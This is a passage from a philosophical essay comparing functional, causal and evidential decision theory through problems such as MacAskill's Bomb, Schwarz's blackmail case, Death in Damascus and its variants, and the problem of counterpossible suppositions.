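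An agent can't get everything FDT offers by binding herself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes "retro blackmail", in which the researcher copies the share-trading program's original code before the program can rewrite itself. He uses the copy to predict whether the program will rewrite itself to refuse to pay. A program that follows CDT won't do so. Rewriting itself now can't affect the old copy, so it would still face the same threat and would lose $150 million by refusing instead of $100 million by paying. If it is sure that the copy would also choose not to rewrite itself, it will pay as much as $49 million to avoid being rewritten. The researcher predicts this and deploys the virus.

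The CDT program still pays when it chooses policies instead of acts, because it treats a forecast made from its old code as fixed. To refuse, it has to treat the copy's decision as varying with its own, as the FDT agent does.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the common view among economists that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. But an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, for the same reason she would pay the experimenters not to show her what is in a closed box B. An FDT agent has no use for the blindfold, because she would leave the $1,000 behind whether or not she could see into the boxes.

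This counts against EDT more than against CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see what's in them, so she wouldn't pay for a blindfold. She would sometimes pay to avoid hearing from a blackmailer, because he would have no reason to start the program if he knew that she never opened her mail. But the harm in that case comes from his reaction to what she will learn. The economists' rule is most plausible for information that nobody else reacts to, and a theory isn't obviously defective because its followers sometimes gain by being hard to reach.

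### A dollar to avoid ruin

Critics of FDT object that its advice comes too late to prevent the blackmail. Schwarz imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and that you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, you shouldn't pay, because people who don't pay are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is "even relevant", since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid the threat.

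Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent can end up in this position. You are also certain that nothing similar will ever happen to you again, so refusing can't earn you a useful reputation.

In 2022 a reader objected that FDT would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing even a $1 demand. If ruin costs $1,000,000, this requires that he mistakenly threaten fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Such a blackmailer is far-fetched but not contradictory, and an FDT agent he threatens will refuse to pay the $1 and lose $1,000,000.

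Soares has a reply that works well against perfect predictors, and it gives MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) its title. On this view, an agent controls what happens by making bad outcomes contradict the way she chooses. If the blackmailer never errs, a refuser who receives a demand is as impossible as two copies of one program giving different answers to the same input. Her refusal makes the demand impossible, so it is odd to complain that she refuses after the demand has come. If the blackmailer can err, her policy only makes the demand unlikely. The agent in Schwarz's example is in a rare but consistent situation, and she still has to decide what to do.

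### The proud agent

Schwarz agrees that people who are known to refuse blackmail have an advantage, and suggests that an agent could gain it through a change in what she wants. Someone with enough pride would rather that she and the blackmailer both suffer than give in. CDT then recommends refusing, and blackmailers who know her character leave her alone. Schwarz makes the same proposal about the twins.

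In mechanical blackmail, the agent refuses to pay only if her pride is worth more than $999,000 to her, the difference between the cost of exposure and the payment. With that much pride, she also refuses the blackmailer who threatens everyone, so her secret comes out, whereas an FDT agent would have paid him $1,000. If the secret were worth $10,000,000 and her pride only $2,000,000, she would pay even a blackmailer who forecasts perfectly, so he would threaten her.

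Her advantage is that she never has to do what she considers worse, given everything she can see. When she refuses, she gets the outcome she prefers. An FDT agent who receives a demand by mistake would rather pay the $1,000 than have her secret exposed, but she refuses anyway.

### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) devised a case with no blackmailer left to defy. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb, which will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which you would choose. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise put nothing in Left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions, and she left a note explaining that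 she predicted Right. You have a happy life, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the bomb. Let V be the value you place on your life, in dollars. The average costs of the two policies, worked out before the prediction, are

Right: almost exactly $100

Left: V ÷ 10²⁴

Left is cheaper on average unless the agent values her life, V, at more than $10²⁶. *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate 1*, in which the LessWrong writer Heighn defends FDT against a critic called omnizoid, gives the same threshold as $100 trillion trillion. People who drive to work to save time, or cross a busy road to shorten a walk, can't consistently value their lives that highly. For someone who values her life at $10 million, the Left policy costs 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average. She should choose it before the prediction, and an FDT agent sticks to it when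 she sees the bomb.

This depends on the predictor being extraordinarily accurate. With a life worth $10 million, FDT recommends Left only if the predictor is wrong less than about once in 100,000 cases. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, like the one in Newcomb's problem, the Left policy would cost $100,000 on average, so an FDT agent would pay the $100 instead.

MacAskill draws a general principle from the case, called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most utility. There are no probabilities left to weigh, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility to tell her what to do. MacAskill thinks that every plausible decision theory has to satisfy this principle, and FDT doesn't. (One could object that nobody should be completely certain about the contents of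 a box, but MacAskill answers that a very similar principle would cover near-certainty.)

Readers of the essay noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. Suppose she saw an empty Left box and took it. A real agent who then finds a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and her response to bombs played no part in the prediction. Even under an updateless theory, she should take Right. The case challenges FDT only if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) specifies this in its version of the case, called Bomb*. This version also removes the simulation and replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up.

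### Is the agent only unlucky?

Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the discussion of MacAskill's essay, says that an agent who takes Left has made an excellent bet and lost. Losing a bet when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in your favor doesn't make it a bad bet. Vaniver, another participant, compares MacAskill's verdict to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

Comparing the agent in Bomb to air passengers ignores when each of them chooses. Passengers decide to fly before they know about the crash, but the agent knows about the bomb and can still take the other box. If someone learned on the runway that her plane was certain to crash, and could still get off, nobody would tell her to stay because flying is usually safe.

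Vaniver has a better example, in which the agent also chooses after learning that she has lost. A predictor offers her a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes him $1 if she doesn't, but he pays winners only if he predicts that they would have paid had they lost. She calls heads and it lands tails. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar. But agents who would keep it never collect their winnings, while agents who would pay gain an average of 50 cents per bet. Most people would think the loser should pay. As with the hitchhiker, though, they may be thinking of honesty, and losing a dollar is much easier to accept than losing a life.

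Demski's reply reflects a disagreement about what a decision problem is. Under CDT and EDT, Bomb is a choice between burning to death and paying $100, and the predictor's record no longer matters. Demski thinks a statement of a decision problem should always include how agents get into it. As Bomb is described, agents who take Left have a one in 10²⁴ chance of seeing a bomb, and given that probability, Left is the best response.

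MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice. Demski correctly answers that an updateless agent chooses a response to each thing she might learn. Even before the tasting, her best policy was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer, so she eats the hummus. FDT agents use evidence as other people do, except where a predictor's treatment of them depends on how they would respond to that evidence.

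The answer shows that FDT is coherent and that the agent would have endorsed the policy beforehand, both of which MacAskill can accept. But it doesn't give her a reason to care about the earlier probabilities once she is in front of the bomb.

### Is the agent a simulation?

Other defenders say that the agent can't be sure she is the real one. Stuart Armstrong argues that if the predictor simulated her looking at the bomb, she is almost certainly the simulation, in which case taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100. The LessWrong contributor dxu similarly replied to Schwarz that someone who refuses the blackmailer is probably a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

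Armstrong's estimate is correct only for an agent who is going to take Left. The predictor runs one simulation whichever box she would take. If she would take Left, the real agent almost never sees a bomb, so an agent who sees one is almost certainly simulated. If she would take Right, the real agent sees the bomb too, so the chance of being the simulation is only about half.

Suppose a CDT agent expects to take Right. Switching to Left would give her an even chance of saving the real agent $100 and an even chance of burning to death, so she sticks to Right. If she expects to take Left, she is almost sure that she is the simulation. Switching to Right would put a bomb in front of a real agent who is about to take Left, so she sticks to Left. As with the ten voters, CDT supports whichever choice she already expects to make, so the possibility that she is a simulation doesn't by itself show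 that she should take Left.

The reply also assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real one. Another participant, who is more familiar with updateless decision theory, considers an agent who cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. So she takes Right. Somebody pointed out that even this agent would have bound herself to Left before opening her eyes. The participant agreed, but noted that the agent could reply that she hadn't done so. The participant didn't know how to answer that, unless such selfishness is itself a mistake.

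### The hitchhiker breaks the principle too

The most effective reply to MacAskill targets his principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, rather than the bomb case. Armstrong and others point out that the hitchhiker in the city is also certain of her situation. She can lose $1,000 or lose nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the money. But drivers leave people in the desert if they are known to follow this principle. Readers who think it is rational to pay the driver must therefore give up Guaranteed Payoffs, and they need another reason if they want to reject FDT's advice about the bomb.

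The agent's decision happens twice, first in the predictor's head and then in front of the boxes. Heighn tries to keep the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks it should apply to the first occasion. But at that point the bomb isn't there yet, and the outcome is only nearly certain. The agent in front of the boxes is asking what to do on the second occasion. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid's reply, says that FDT appeals to people because they confuse the procedure they would want to have with the choice that is rational.

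MacAskill makes the same distinction and uses it to explain the hitchhiker case. On the view he calls Global CDT, we should judge acts, characters and everything else by their effects. The best kind of person to be in the desert is one who will pay, because being that kind of person causes the driver to stop. The act of paying is still irrational. This is consistent with Guaranteed Payoffs, but anyone who holds the view has to accept that the hitchhiker makes a mistake when she hands over the money.

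*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers FDT's defenders a way to accept this. It suggests that they stop presenting their theory as an account of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it is good to commit yourself in advance to refusing blackmail, so why not commit yourself now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit yourself to? The essay compares this to resolving at night to get up early. Someone who has made the commitment takes the Left box out of loyalty to her past self, and needn't claim that burning to death is the rational choice. (The essay's author actually thinks that the usual LessWrong view is closer to the truth, and leaves open whether anyone could keep such a resolution with her life at stake.)

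The proposal makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but it doesn't handle Bomb as well as it seems to. MacAskill's predictor is long dead. If she made her prediction before the agent committed, the commitment could not have caused her to leave the bomb out, so a causal theorist would have had no reason to make it. The same problem arises in retro blackmail. The essay replies that hardly anyone has predicted our earlier selves closely enough for this to matter, which is reasonable about real life but doesn't resolve the problem in Bomb.

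Someone can also hold that paying the driver is fully rational and still refuse to take the Left box when she sees the bomb in it. She might say that an agent should stick to a policy only if having it has left her better off. The hitchhiker's readiness to pay got her out of the desert, and a readiness to leave $1,000 behind put the million in box B. A policy of refusing blackmail has not helped an agent who has just received the demand, and a policy of taking Left has not helped one who is looking at the bomb, because in both cases the predictor misread her. On this principle she pays the driver, takes only box B, pays the blackmailer and takes the Right box. But good predictors will foresee that she abandons any policy that has failed her, so the blackmailer will threaten her and the bomb will be in the Left box. Nearly every time, she will lose $1,000 to the blackmailer and $100 for taking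 Right, while an FDT agent nearly always keeps both sums.

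## Death in Damascus: when each choice argues for the other

Whatever she expects to do, a CDT agent takes both boxes, defects against her twin and ignores the termite letter. But with Spencer and Wells's two buttons, as soon as she expects to press one, the other looks better. The best-known problem of this kind comes from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, which also discusses Newcomb's problem. They retell an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces versions of the story back to at least the ninth century. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which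 is filled in weeks ahead from very reliable predictions.

In Soares and Levinstein's 2020 version, the agent values survival at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Death has already predicted where she will be tomorrow. He never makes a mistake and can't change his plans. She dies if they are in the same city and otherwise survives.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
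| She stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| She flees to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Let p be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, her options are worth

Staying: (1 − p) × $1,000

Fleeing: p × $1,000 − $1

Since Death never errs, p is also her probability of staying. If she is sure she will stay, fleeing looks worth $999 and staying looks worth nothing. If she is sure she will flee, staying looks worth $1,000 and fleeing looks worth −$1. Either way, she would rather do the opposite of what she expects to do. In Newcomb's problem she didn't need to know how likely box B was to be full, because taking both boxes was better by $1,000 regardless. Here the better choice depends on p, which in turn depends on what she thinks she will do.

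An FDT agent has no such difficulty, because on her graph Death's location varies with her decision:

```
Output of procedure → Death's location → Payoff
Output of procedure → Act → Payoff
```

If her procedure returns "stay", she dies in Damascus. If it returns "flee", she dies in Aleppo and is $1 poorer. She stays and saves the dollar. EDT gives the same advice. The LessWrong page *Death in Damascus* describes an EDT agent as thinking itself doomed in both cities and choosing the one where its last days will be more comfortable. (The page adds that an updateless agent would first ask how Death decides whom to speak to. Soares and Levinstein's calculation assumes that he would have come to her door whichever city she was going to choose.)

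### Where deliberation comes to rest

Causal theorists usually answer with Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation, in which the agent's own leanings count as evidence. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that she will stay. Staying then looks worth $100 and fleeing $899. She knows that she tends to do what looks best, so she becomes more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. If her probability of staying falls to 70%, staying looks worth $300 and fleeing $699, so she keeps leaning towards Aleppo. If it falls as far as 40%, the values are $600 and $399, and she starts to lean back. Provided she adjusts gradually enough, she ends up where the two options look equally good:

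(1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000 − $1

p = 1,001 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5005

At this equilibrium she assigns a probability of 0.5005 to staying and 0.4995 to fleeing. Both options look worth $499.50 to her, so thinking longer gives her no reason to favor either one.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both hold that a rational agent should choose from this position. Joyce argues that she can see without effort which option looks better to her, and that this is evidence about where Death is, so she ought to use it before acting. Arntzenius treats the gradual process only as a way to find the equilibrium, and thinks an ideally rational agent would be at it from the start.

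She still has to choose a city, and Joyce allows her to pick either. In their 2017 version of the paper, Soares and Levinstein argue that her choices should match her probabilities. If she faced many such problems and predictably stayed 90% of the time, her belief that she would stay about half the time would be a bad forecast. They therefore suppose that she tosses a mental coin with the right bias, and that Death can foresee how it lands. CDT agents then flee slightly less than half the time and die wherever they go, and following the theory costs them an average of 50 cents.

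The loss is tiny, but it is strange to value each city at $499.50 when you know you will die in whichever one you choose. According to the LessWrong page, Yudkowsky put a related objection to Joyce in conversation. The agent chooses a city and is also offered a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. She calculates that she has about an even chance of surviving in either city, so she values the ticket at about $5.50, buys it, and loses her dollar every time.

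Armendt defends CDT without requiring the agent to reach equilibrium. At any moment, the rational act is whichever one CDT ranks highest given her beliefs at the time. The advice may keep changing, as a good adviser's would if news kept arriving, but each recommendation is correct when she gets it. Deliberation also takes time and effort, so she can reasonably stop early. Once she sees that it is heading for a tie, she can "just pick".

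This is a good answer to the original story, in which both cities are equally bad and no theory could help. It is less satisfying when fleeing costs $1, because it allows an agent to pay for nothing. And the loss can be much larger than 50 cents, as an example in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. An agent may take one of three boxes. A transparent box holds £100, and a demon has filled the other two according to which box she expects the agent to take:

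| | Demon expects red | Demon expects green | Demon expects transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the demon is never wrong, EDT and FDT agents take the red box and get £120. A CDT agent who expects to take red would rather take green. If she starts out thinking all three predictions are equally likely, she settles on a two-thirds probability of taking red and a one-third probability of taking green, at which point she expects £110 from either. If the demon also foresees how she breaks the tie, she gets £120 two-thirds of the time and £70 otherwise, an average of about £103.

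### A coin that Death can't predict

Arif Ahmed, the defender of EDT, sharpened the problem in 2014 by giving the agent a chance to escape. In Soares and Levinstein's version, called Random Coin, travel to Aleppo is free. A man named Rhinehart offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1 that will choose her city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he knows where she will be.

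People who buy the coin survive half the time, and everyone else dies. EDT and FDT both value each city at $0 and the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, so they recommend buying it. They would recommend it at any price below $500.

Under CDT, the values are

Staying: (1 − p) × $1,000

Going to Aleppo: p × $1,000

Buying the coin: $499

The first two always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more. The coin can never come first, whatever the agent believes, and she would turn it down even if it cost only a cent. Further deliberation doesn't help, because Armendt tells her to follow CDT's current ranking, and the coin never tops that ranking however long she deliberates.

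Causal theorists reply that she doesn't need to buy a coin. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, points out that if she can randomise in her own head, and Death can't foresee the result, she gets the same chance of survival for nothing. The outcome therefore depends on what Death can foresee. Schwarz goes through the possibilities in a blog post, *Dicing with death*. With the prices used here, the average payoffs are

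| What Death can foresee | CDT agent, undecided between the cities | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how she breaks a tie | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only how she breaks a tie | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, but only because Schwarz doesn't count remaining undecided as an option for the EDT agent. If she could leave the choice to an unpredictable tie-break, she would. The CDT agent does far worse in the third row, which is Ahmed's problem.

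Lu doubts that the third row is possible, but it is coherent if Death knows more about the agent than how she reasons. Lu doesn't see how Death could predict the way the agent will break the tie when she can't predict it herself. Her past behaviour is no guide, because she has never been in this situation, and a simulation of her reasoning would reach the same tie and stop. But a simulation could also include whatever breaks the tie. A program may be unable to predict its random-number generator's output, while somebody with a copy of the program and the generator's starting number can work it out in advance.

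Schwarz accepts the third row and concludes that, on reasonable assumptions, CDT endorses nothing in it. An agent who is evenly undecided knows that Death has foreseen how she will break the tie, so staying undecided is worth nothing to her. Either city then looks worth $500, which makes her indecision unstable. If she is certain that she will buy the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo then looks worth $500, which is $1 more than the coin, so this state is unstable too. Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward". Perhaps decision theory has no advice for such a case, or perhaps it needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. Ranking them by how well off the agent can expect to be in each would favour the coin. That would solve the problem, but it would use EDT's figures wherever CDT's fail.

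He also questions whether buying the coin is obviously right. Suppose you have to give up both your arms for it. If you are confident that you will do so, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with your arms intact. But everyone who goes straight to Aleppo meets Death there. Whether you should ignore this when you imagine switching is the old dispute about what to hold fixed.

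Lu says buying the coin is a mistake, and compares it to using a gadget when you take a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The gadget randomises the direction of your shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar on your hand. If the goalkeeper watches your movements, you should use it. If he decides which way to dive as you step onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, Lu thinks you shouldn't, because his dive is already settled. But if he still saves 99% of ordinary kicks, the gadget raises your chance of scoring from 1% to 50%, and many players would accept the scar for that.

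### Death on Olympus

Soares and Levinstein wanted a case that would count against every standard version of CDT, including any that recommended the coin. In Death on Olympus, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death again predicts where she will be. Escaping him is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she can talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. So dying there is worth $500 after the cost of the climb, and surviving there is worth −$1.

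| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed, so for her each city dominates Olympus. She goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents both climb Olympus and get $500. The EDT agent climbs because climbing is evidence that Death will be on Olympus, and the FDT agent climbs because Death's prediction depends on her decision.

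CDT ranks Olympus below both cities at every stage of deliberation, so neither the equilibrium reply nor the "just pick" reply answers this case. The only exception Soares and Levinstein know of is Wolfgang Spohn's unusual form of CDT, which also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Lu's doubt about the tie-break still matters, because if Death couldn't foresee which city a CDT agent would pick, the agent would survive half the time and average $500, the same as those who climb Olympus.

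### How far the agreement goes

Soares and Levinstein think that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, and that these cases are better evidence because more people will agree about them. They find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin. Lu would refuse it, but Spencer and Wells, who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, reject CDT's advice in a very similar case. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes. If he expected her to take one of them, he put all the money in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each. CDT always values at least one box at $50 or more, so it never recommends the envelope, but Spencer and Wells think she should take it. They compare this to a commuter choosing between two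 highways and a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, and whichever highway she chooses is probably the slow one, because other commuters think as she does.

*Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* considers whether risk aversion can help CDT when combined with the kind of deliberation that Arntzenius, Joyce and Armendt describe. A cautious agent might well prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. But however cautious a CDT agent is, she won't buy the coin, because by her calculation at least one city offers as good a chance of survival and saves her the dollar. Nor will she go up Olympus, which looks worse to her wherever Death is.

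Lu says that CDT agents who meet Death have simply been given bad options, as two-boxers say about Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells's account of good fortune suggests why this excuse is weaker here. Two-boxers usually choose in rooms that contain only $1,000, and they take all of it. In Random Coin, everyone chooses between one safe city and one deadly city, and the CDT agent reliably goes to the deadly one.

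So these problems are a stronger challenge to CDT than Newcomb's problem is, but they don't favour FDT over EDT, which recommends the same acts. Soares and Levinstein say that EDT is right for the wrong reason, because it treats Death's whereabouts like any other correlation. That complaint has to rest on cases like the termite letter, where following a correlation costs the EDT agent money. Someone who buys the coin also doesn't have to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Under Spencer and Wells's narrower rule, she must still take both, because she can know that she will do so and that CDT ranks it highest. She can't know both of these things about going to either city, so the rule allows her to buy the coin.

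## Does functional decision theory itself yield these verdicts?

An FDT agent climbs Olympus because her graph has an arrow from her decision procedure to Death's location. Soares and Levinstein drew that arrow when they set up the problem. An agent can use FDT's formula to decide what to do once she has a graph, but not to find the right graph. If the graph determines the verdict, FDT deserves credit for it only when it also gives her a reason to accept that graph.

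### Who draws the arrows

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a formula that has no graph. It uses an operator called "true", which would adjust the agent's beliefs to represent a world where a given logical statement holds. They don't know how to define this operator, so they give the agent a graph as an input, as CDT does, and draw one for each problem. The table shows the result of drawing a single arrow differently. Each added arrow is as strong as the correlation in the problem.

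| Problem | Arrow from the agent's procedure | FDT's verdict | Verdict with that arrow changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | To the prediction | Take one box | Without it, take both |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | To the twin's act | Cooperate | Without it, defect |
| Mechanical blackmail | To the forecast | Refuse | Without it, pay |
| Smoking lesion | None to the lesion | Smoke | With one, refrain |
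| Termite letter | None to the termites | Refuse | With one, pay |

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog complains in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) that FDT therefore has no real content. One reader replied that causal graphs have much the same problem, because Pearl defines causes in terms of interventions and it isn't clear what an intervention ultimately is.

That reply is fair as philosophy, but there is a practical difference. An experimenter can test whether studying helps students pass by assigning some of them to study. Nobody can make a fixed function return a different output to see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

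Soares and Levinstein think the right graph is clear in all the problems they discuss. They say that two copies of one function must change together, whatever the correct theory turns out to be. This principle is enough for twins who run the same program, or for a Death who runs the agent's own procedure. It doesn't cover a predictor who uses a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent. For that case, they say they also need an account of when two different procedures are similar enough, and they don't have one.

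### Supposing the impossible

When an FDT agent that in fact takes one box considers taking both, it has to suppose that a fixed function returns something it can't return. Philosophers call this kind of supposition counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to asking what elliptic curves would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false.

Mathematicians make impossible suppositions whenever they prove something by contradiction. As Schwarz points out, they then accept whatever follows, however absurd. For example, someone who supposes that there is a largest prime soon derives a contradiction, which completes the proof. If FDT agents reasoned like this, they would conclude that if their procedure returned "two boxes", box B would be empty, but also that it would hold a million dollars and that it would hold a round square. They could not assign an expected utility to an option with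 all these consequences.

MacAskill considers an agent who instead imagines the closest world where the arithmetic is different. He suspects that world's laws of nature would be so unlike ours that it would contain no atoms and nothing of value. On that reading, an FDT agent would prefer whatever output her procedure actually returned, because every alternative would involve a world with nothing of value.

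Schwarz's second worry is that supposing a different output can make an agent's probabilities inconsistent. Suppose her decision procedure in fact returns "one box", and she considers the supposition that it returns "two boxes". Under that supposition, she gives "two boxes" a probability of 1. If she also remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, she must give "one box" a probability of 1, because the axioms entail that the procedure returns it. But the two outputs are incompatible, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

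This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that James Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions will choose as if she were maximising expected utility. Such theorems are a large part of the case for standard decision theories, because they don't depend on intuitions about particular examples. Joyce's theorem covers both EDT and CDT, which he treats as sharing one account of value and differing only in what an agent should believe on the supposition that she performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theorem covers FDT too, because FDT simply fills in those beliefs in another way.

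Schwarz doubts this because Joyce's theorem requires the supposed beliefs to be coherent and requires an agent who supposes an act to be certain that she performs it. FDT breaks the second requirement in blackmail cases. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, an agent who supposes that her procedure returns "refuse" gives only a 0.09% probability to refusing a demand, because in all other cases she receives no demand.

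A defender could restate the theorem for outputs instead of acts, since the agent is certain of the output she supposes. But the coherence requirement would still apply, and the defender would still need to check the rest of the proof. Losing the theorem wouldn't change FDT's advice in any of the test problems, but the case for FDT would depend more on those problems because it would have one fewer general argument.

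### Can the impossibility be avoided?

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure that such suppositions made sense. They asked which laws of logic would be broken if a deterministic program returned something it doesn't return, and what would happen to other logical statements. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They pointed out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably impossible. An FDT agent also only needs to know how a few things, such as a forecast, would differ if her procedure returned something else.

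The comparison helps while the agent is undecided, since she doesn't yet know which of her options is impossible. But it doesn't settle what she should hold fixed. A mathematician who wonders whether a conjecture is false asks what the world is like if it is. An FDT agent who did only that would be treating her output as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that others hope to develop this "evidential version of FDT", but they say it would need conditional probabilities for false logical statements, which nobody has defined.

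The most detailed reply is Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). Kocurek favours CDT but grants FDT its verdicts for the sake of argument. He argues that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible. If 12 won the lottery, then 12 could not have been 7, but the winning number could have been 7. Similarly, the function an agent actually runs could not have returned a different output, but she could have run a different function. Few people know exactly which function describes how they decide, so they can naturally ask what would have happened if their procedure, whatever it is, had returned "two boxes". Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent could suppose she is the kind of person who takes both boxes.

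Kocurek thinks this reading still gives FDT's answers to Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a version of it and concluded that it wouldn't help. They argue that the predictor forecasts the function the agent really runs, so the agent would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts that function predicts something else. But she wouldn't have to imagine this if the predictor studied her, because had she run a different function, the predictor would have studied someone running that function and made a different forecast.

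The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder. Suppose two copies of one program are on opposite sides of the universe. If the first had been a different program, the second would presumably have stayed the same, so the first does better by defecting. To get cooperation, the agent has to suppose that the function they share returns a different output from the one it actually returns, which is again impossible. Kocurek's three examples don't include the twin case, which is the strongest one for changing both choices together.

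Kocurek also accepts that an agent who is certain which function she runs, such as a program that can read its own code, can't avoid the impossibility. For these agents, Kocurek answers Schwarz's worry about incoherence by distinguishing two meanings of words like "not". A theorist describing an agent's beliefs uses "not" in the ordinary way, and the probabilities in the description add up to 1. The agent may use "not" differently within her supposition, so "A" and "not A" can both hold there. On this view, supposing something impossible means trying out another interpretation of the words that express it.

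This is a good answer to the charge that FDT's probabilities must be incoherent. It doesn't establish the verdicts, because there are many interpretations and the agent needs to know which are reasonable. Kocurek says that which ones are reasonable depends on context, and that the problem of counterpossibles "lingers" to that extent. An agent could coherently suppose that her procedure returns "two boxes" while box B stays full, so FDT needs a reason for her to suppose that the box is empty.

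### The Scottish and English predictor

MacAskill's next objection is that a predictor can do well without running anything like the agent's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, the predictor could go by nationality. The predictor could also know how the agent has behaved before, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour so that she finds it hard to leave behind. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. If FDT's defenders reply that the forecast still depends on the agent's output in some looser sense, MacAskill says they need to explain that dependence. He regards FDT as "a promissory note" until they do.

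Abram Demski replied that an FDT agent could accept two-boxing in these cases. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), an essay by a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, agrees, arguing that Scots who understand how the predictor works should take both boxes and get the best outcome of all.

This seems right if the agent knows the method. Suppose the predictor fills box B for every Scot and for nobody else. A Scot then knows that the million is there, and she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Even EDT recommends this, because once she takes her nationality into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. One-boxers will still be richer on average, but only because more of them are Scots. The chocolate abstainers had fewer headaches for a similar reason. (If the predictor in Bomb had gone by nationality, FDT would tell the agent to pay the $100.)

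Often the agent knows only that the predictor has a good record. Suppose she thinks there is a probability r that he predicts her choice by modelling her reasoning, with 99% accuracy, and that otherwise his forecast doesn't depend on her decision procedure. Taking one box then raises the chance that the opaque box is full by 0.98 × r, which is worth r × $980,000, and costs her the $1,000 in the other box. FDT therefore recommends taking one box if r is above about 0.1%. So MacAskill overstates how often FDT recommends two-boxing, at least when the agent can't rule out that the predictor has modelled her.

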